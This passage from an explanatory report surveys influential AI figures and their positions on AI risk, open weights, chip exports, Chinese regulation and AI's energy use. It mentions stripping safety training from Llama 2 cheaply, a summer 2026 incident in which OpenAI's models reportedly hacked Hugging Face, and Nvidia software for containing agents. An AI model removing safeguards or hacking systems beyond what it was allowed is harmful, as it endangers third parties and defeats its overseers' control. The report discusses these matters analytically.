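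### Mark Zuckerberg and the dispute over open weights

Zuckerberg had the most freedom to act of the eight because he holds a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares. He could give away the company's models without anyone else's agreement. According to TIME's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), publishing the Llama weights put pressure on competitors who sell access to their models and helped Meta attract researchers.

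Mark Zuckerberg set out the safety case for open models in an open letter on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He argued that open models reduce the risk of unintentional harm, which includes the catastrophic scenarios of science fiction, because many more people can inspect and test them. For intentional harm, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check by running the models on far more computers. He also thought it unrealistic to keep models from China by closing them, because a hostile state could steal the weights.

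Critics had several answers:

- **Safeguards come off.** Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200, with its abilities intact. Inspection by thousands of well-meaning people does not help against someone who simply retrains the model.
- **More computers do not always favor the defender.** They may do so in cybersecurity, where a defender can use AI to find and fix flaws first. In biology an attacker needs to succeed only once, and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute however much computing power a government has.
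- **Nobody can take the weights back.** Hassabis made this point to Perrigo about Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek: once a model is open, "the whole world can use it for anything". In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model for military use, although Meta's license forbade it.

The evidence in 2024 nevertheless favored Zuckerberg's position on the models that existed then. A week after his letter, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The risk from releasing a model depends on how much it adds to what a malicious person could already do with a search engine, and Llama 3.1 probably added little. But this defense weakens as each generation of models becomes more capable, whereas the balance-of-power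 argument was supposed to hold for all of them.

In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models' weights if their abilities changed in a way that made publishing irresponsible. In July 2025, in a letter about superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, in April 2026 without publishing the weights, which broke with the practice Zuckerberg had defended in 2024. The company said it hoped to open later versions. Safety may have been the reason for the change, but Meta had also spent enormous sums on its new lab and had more to lose by giving the results away.

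### Rohit Prasad

Prasad led Amazon's AGI team under the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, so he had much less power than the others. Chow notes that Amazon trailed Microsoft and Google in large language models. This was the main criticism of Prasad's work.

In his email to Chow, Prasad wrote that it did not matter how many years AGI took, and that the pursuit of the "most advanced, trusted and sustainable AI" drove his team. The closest he came to discussing risk was the word "trusted". Aspen Ideas lists him as a board director of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with academics and civil society groups. That role suggests an interest in responsible AI but does not show his views on misuse or loss of control.

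Prasad has since left Amazon. Jassy announced the departure on 17 December 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*). In a message published by Amazon, Jassy wrote that Prasad had decided to leave at the end of the year and credited Prasad's organization with twelve foundation models. Peter DeSantis, a longtime executive in Amazon's cloud business, took over the AGI team.

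On 7 October 2026 Prasad became chief executive of Boston Dynamics, a Hyundai-owned maker of humanoid robots, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026). He is the only one of the eight known to have changed employers since the 2024 list, and this is his first time heading a company.

### Liang Rubo and Wang Xiaochuan

Liang ran ByteDance, but he had less control than his title suggested. Fortune's *Zhang Yiming* reports that Zhang, the founder, was still said to be involved in decisions after handing over to Liang and may hold most of the voting shares.

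Liang's public worry was about falling behind. TIME reports that in January 2024 he told a company meeting that this was "an era of great change" and urged staff to "escape the gravity of mediocrity". Lim (2024) places the speech among similar laments from other Chinese technology executives who feared they had been too slow. ByteDance caught up quickly. Its chatbot, released under the name Doubao in 2023, had overtaken Baidu's as the most popular in China by May 2024.

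American politicians complained instead about the company's Chinese ownership. TIME writes that Congress decided in March 2024 to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, but only the House of Representatives had voted by then. The bill became law in April. ByteDance fought the law in court and lost, and in January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's American business. The dispute was about data and propaganda, so it isn't evidence of Liang's view of advanced AI.

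Liang remains ByteDance's chairman and chief executive, according to TIME's August 2026 profile, and Doubao had 345 million monthly users in March. The company's newer Seed models use software tools to carry out long tasks, the kind of autonomy that worried Hassabis. At a company conference in June, Liang talked about building "world-class large model capabilities" and tools that inspire creativity. Neither of TIME's profiles of him includes a remark by him on risk.

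Wang Xiaochuan had more direct authority over a much smaller company, his startup Baichuan. He won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics at 17 and later ran the search engine Sogou. Baichuan raised $300 million within six months from investors including Alibaba and Tencent, and TIME put its value at $2.7 billion in 2024. TIME quotes him about a product, an assistant that asks follow-up questions until the user's request is clear.

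Tech Buzz China (2026) listed him as Baichuan's founder and chief executive in June 2026 and collected some of his statements in Chinese. Most are about medicine, which he has made the company's focus. He argues that medicine is not a narrow niche, because any AI technology can be useful in it, and that 99.99 percent of people underestimate the coming change. He expects large models to make the world "flatter", meaning more equal. These claims are about benefits, and none deals with misuse or loss of control.

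The two men's silence about safety in these sources is weak evidence that they are indifferent to it. Both companies need the Chinese government's approval before releasing a model to the public, so an executive with doubts about safety has an obvious reason to raise them with officials rather than reporters.

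## Chip makers, an investor, officials, a funder and a researcher: posts and views on risk

The eight heads of AI developers depended on two of the other Leaders for their hardware. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, designs the chips that most developers use, and C.C. Wei's company, TSMC, manufactures them. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia, but TSMC makes those chips too.

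Chips were scarce in 2024, so both men influenced how fast a developer could grow. That September, Larry Ellison of Oracle told investors that he and Elon Musk had taken Huang to dinner and begged him to accept more of their money for chips.

### Jensen Huang

By the time TIME's list came out, Nvidia had briefly been the world's most valuable company, worth more than $3 trillion. Huang had seen the market for AI chips before many of his competitors. Perrigo recounts that Huang delivered an early Nvidia supercomputer to OpenAI in person in 2016.

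According to iTnews Asia's *Nvidia CEO says countries must build sovereign AI infrastructure*, Huang told a government summit in Dubai seven months before the list that fears about AI were overblown and that governments had successfully regulated cars and aviation. Sterling (2024), reporting for Reuters, quotes him blaming "some interests" for wanting to scare people into leaving the technology to others. In the same talk he urged countries to build AI infrastructure, which would require buying chips, as fast as they could.

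Jensen Huang was still fairly mild in March 2026. Asked about Anthropic, he said "Warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). By September he was openly attacking Altman and Dario Amodei. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that he called their "doomsday narratives" irresponsible and suspected "ulterior reasons". He also told CBS News that the world had a "0% chance" of ending in 2030.

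His arguments are of uneven quality:

- **The estimates are not science.** The podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang said it had no basis in research. Hinton largely agrees, as Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, points out: he has called such figures a "wild guess". But if nobody has the evidence to calculate the probability, nobody can put it at zero either. Huang's zero is easier to defend because it covers only the next few years.
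- **The alarmists have a horrible track record.** This would be true of people who predict extinction whether or not they were right about the danger, since nobody would be around to record a correct prediction.
- **Governments should regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm.** Huang compared AI to cars, which became safer as they developed. That works for accidents a society can learn from. People who worry about loss of control think the first serious failure might be the last.

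Hong notes that developing AI at full speed helps Nvidia sell chips, though more spending on security would too. Altman and Amodei also have commercial interests, so motives don't settle the question.

In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) accuses Huang of reversing his statement, made weeks earlier, that companies should pause or slow down if they felt out of control. The contradiction is smaller than Dina suggests, because Huang also told CBS that the industry should go "not faster than we should", which leaves room for a pause.

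In late September Nvidia released software for containing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. One part restricts the files and networks an agent can reach, and another runs on separate hardware and can cut the agent off within milliseconds. Nvidia said the software could have stopped OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face that summer. The hack was an actual harm, so even by Huang's own standard it is a fit subject for regulation.

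In October Huang said he would stop supplying chips to a customer that was building unsafe AI, though he would talk to the company first, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). Nvidia also pledged $250 million over five years for safety research in Britain.

A month later a scandal raised doubts about how well Nvidia knew its customers. Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned. He had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China and who had ties to Megaspeed, a Singaporean buyer of Nvidia chips. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*, cites a report in The Information that the relationship helped at least $7.5 billion worth of chips reach China, some of them under US export restrictions.

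The board first rejected Huang's offer to return, then unanimously reinstated him on 23 November. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that President Trump took credit for the reversal. Governance experts told CBS News that the reversal damaged the board's credibility (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, 2026).

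On 3 December Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, where Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his prepared text, he denied giving Alice Huang confidential information and said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). This leaves open whether customers diverted chips without Nvidia suspecting it. If Nvidia could lose track of billions of dollars' worth of chips, it would struggle to find out which customer was training an unsafe model.

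Huang remains chief executive while Congress investigates, and he still disagrees with Amodei about legal chip sales to China. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his argument that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while Amodei opposes selling China powerful chips at all.

### C.C. Wei

In one way, Wei's position was stronger than Huang's, because a developer could switch to another chip designer but would probably still need TSMC. TSMC's revenue rose 30 percent to a record $90.1 billion in 2024, according to Fortune.

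It also put him between the American and Chinese governments. The United States had awarded TSMC more than $6 billion for a factory in Arizona, while many of TSMC's customers were Chinese. Pillay (2024) quotes Wei telling an audience at Yale, "I don't make a public comment on China". The profile includes no comment from him on what people might do with the AI his chips make possible.

Like Nvidia, TSMC could not always control where its chips ended up. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor, although US rules had cut off Huawei's supply in 2020. Reuters reported that the chip matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied dealing with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, alerted the US government and said it had shipped nothing to Huawei since September 2020.

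TSMC's *Executives* lists Wei as chairman and chief executive in 2026, and his term on the board runs until June 2027. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei named one of Time magazine's 100 most influential* (2026) reports that TIME put him on its general list of influential people in April 2026. Huang, one of his biggest customers, wrote the profile.

### Masayoshi Son

Son decided where SoftBank invested about $9 billion a year in AI. SoftBank also owned most of Arm, whose chip designs are in nearly every smartphone.

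At a shareholders' meeting on 21 June 2024, Son predicted AGI within three to five years and artificial superintelligence "10,000 times smarter" than humans within ten. According to Robson (2024), in *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*, he expected AGI to be only about ten times smarter than people and thought that such a small gap would not require them to change how they live. There is no unit for measuring such multiples, so they mainly show his enthusiasm. TIME reports that he told the shareholders, "Masayoshi Son was born to realize ASI". The machine he presented as his life's purpose, one far beyond human understanding, is the kind that people who fear loss of control have in mind.

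Critics point out that Masayoshi Son's Vision Fund invested billions in WeWork, the office-rental company that went bankrupt in 2023, and that SoftBank sold its Nvidia shares in 2019, before the AI boom. Fortune (2024) reports that the fund lost a record $32 billion in the year to March 2023, then made $4.6 billion the next year, partly thanks to Arm and ByteDance.

Since then his bets have grown much larger. In January 2025 he stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a plan by SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle to spend $500 billion on American data centers. Musk said the partners did not have the money, and Altman replied that Musk was wrong. In October 2025 SoftBank sold the new Nvidia stake it had bought after the 2019 sale, partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI. By the end of the year it owned about 11 percent of OpenAI. Fortune listed Son as SoftBank's chairman and chief executive in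 2025.

### Zhuang Rongwen and China's rules

Zhuang headed the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the Chinese internet. He could keep an AI model off the Chinese market, a power no American official had in 2024. His agency fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion in 2022 for breaking data security laws.

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, and exempt models that a company or laboratory uses only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. This is formally a filing, but in practice officials test the model and the company waits for permission to launch.

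Providers must also "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". The measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the state, along with terrorism, discrimination, obscenity and false information. A technical standard of February 2024 turned these duties into numbers:

- The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.
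- It writes at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample.
- It writes at least 500 questions the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample.

The third test keeps developers from passing the other two with a model that refuses everything sensitive.

The obvious objection to the rules is that they are political censorship, and the government does not really dispute that it controls political content. It did respond to the complaint that the rules would hold back Chinese companies. The April 2023 draft required output to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee, but the final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. The rules have evidently not stopped companies from releasing models. TIME counted more than 40 approved models in 2024, but the agency's list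 already had 117 services that spring, and it had 346 by the end of March 2025.

Later rules go beyond political content. Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for AI ethics rules and monitoring of AI's risks. In December 2025 the agency published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. These would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over if a user threatened suicide.

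A non-binding safety framework mentions loss of control. A standards committee published it under the agency's guidance in September 2024 and revised it a year later. All of this is policy, and even a speech by Zhuang would be weak evidence of what he personally fears, because he speaks in public as a party official. He still headed the agency in 2025.

### Faisal Al Bannai

Al Bannai's research council could spend millions of dollars of Abu Dhabi's money training models without having to earn it back. By some measures, its Falcon models were the best open models in the world when they came out in 2023. He told TIME that he released them to gain credibility for the UAE and attract talent. Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo have since made agreements to use them.

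Zuckerberg argued that open models were safer. Al Bannai argues that, to be independent, countries need an alternative to the "proprietary AI from the large players". According to a press release from AETOSWire, he said at a summit in Abu Dhabi that companies control their closed models, including the data.

His commitment to openness has limits. The license for the largest Falcon model, Falcon 180B, required companies to get permission before selling access to it. He also planned proprietary models for governments and businesses, trained on hospital records and other private data, which he called "the real jewel".

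Al Bannai's earlier career gives critics more reason to worry about privacy. He founded the cybersecurity company DarkMatter, which Reuters reported in 2019 had taken over a UAE program in which former American intelligence operatives spied on foreign governments, militants and human rights activists. DarkMatter described its work as defensive. In May 2025, Al Bannai still ran the council and advised the UAE's president.

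### Officials outside the Leaders section

Most of the officials on the 2024 list were in categories other than Leaders, although one of them, Gina Raimondo, was on the cover. EnterpriseAM's *ATRC head Faisal Al Bannai and G42 chair Sheikh Tahnoon make it* notes that Sheikh Tahnoon, who is the UAE's national security adviser and much more powerful than Al Bannai, was a Shaper.

| Official | Post in September 2024 | What happened next |
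|---|---|---|
| Gina Raimondo | US secretary of commerce | Left office in January 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | Left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Left office in January 2025 |
| Lina Khan | Chair, US Federal Trade Commission | Left office in January 2025 |
| Thierry Breton | European commissioner for the internal market | Resigned on 16 September 2024 |

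All five had left their posts within six months of the list. The Americans left after Trump won the election, and his administration renamed Kelly's institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Breton accused the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, of asking France to replace him. Zhuang and Al Bannai, whose governments do not change by election, kept their posts.

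### Cari Tuna

Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away. TIME's *Cari Tuna* (2024) puts Open Philanthropy's total giving at $3 billion, of which about $400 million had gone to AI. That made it one of the largest funders of AI safety, a field with few other donors.

In 2015 it made its first large grant for AI risk, giving $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, for a research program that Musk had started with $10 million. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and TIME also mentions an investment in Anthropic in 2021. It therefore had ties to two of the companies whose products the research it funded was meant to make safe.

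In response to the charge of neglecting present harms, Tuna linked them to later risks and said she was proud to fund research into making AI systems "reliable and safe". This is a reasonable defense of research that serves both purposes, but it does not explain how the organization divided its money between them.

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly because it wanted to work with more donors. Tuna and Moskovitz remained its main funders.

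### Sasha Luccioni

Luccioni's influence came from measuring what companies had not disclosed, since she had no power to build, fund or ban anything. In 2020 she helped create a tool that estimates the carbon emissions of a piece of code, and developers have downloaded it more than a million times, according to TIME.

Two years later she and two colleagues estimated the emissions of BLOOM, a large open language model. The electricity for training produced about 25 metric tons of carbon dioxide. Manufacturing the hardware and powering it while idle brought the total to about 50 tons. BLOOM was trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear, so the same training elsewhere could have produced several times as much.

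She then turned to the energy that models consume in use. For *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell ran 88 models on ten tasks. On average, a thousand uses took 0.002 kilowatt-hours for classifying text, 0.047 for generating text and 2.9 for generating images, about 60 times as much as for generating text. This supports her advice to choose a small model for a small job.

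Skeptics reply that even the larger figures are tiny for any one person. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much energy as watching television for nine seconds. Luccioni, Strubell and Kate Crawford argued earlier that year that greater efficiency can raise total consumption, because people use more of what becomes cheaper. Both points can be true, but total consumption matters more for the climate.

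The energy rating that TIME expected in 2024 came out in February 2025 and covered 166 models. It provides little information about the most popular chatbots because outsiders cannot measure closed models in the same way. Luccioni still led Hugging Face's climate work in 2025.

### Catastrophic risk or present harms

In a TED talk in October 2023, Luccioni argued that discussion of AI ending humanity distracts from damage people can already measure and reduce. Her examples included emissions, the use of artists' work without consent, and bias. She cited the case of Porcha Woodruff, a Detroit woman whom police arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software wrongly matched her photograph.

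People who put catastrophe first answer that some harms must be prevented before anyone can measure them, because they could not be undone. Tuna tries to avoid choosing which harms to put first. Bias and loss of control do have a common source, since developers cannot fully determine what a model learns. Research on that problem could help with both, but it would not address emissions, which are Luccioni's main subject.

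Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The result counts against Luccioni's argument as it applies to public opinion. The experiments did not cover legislators' time or research budgets, where attention to one problem is more likely to take away from another.
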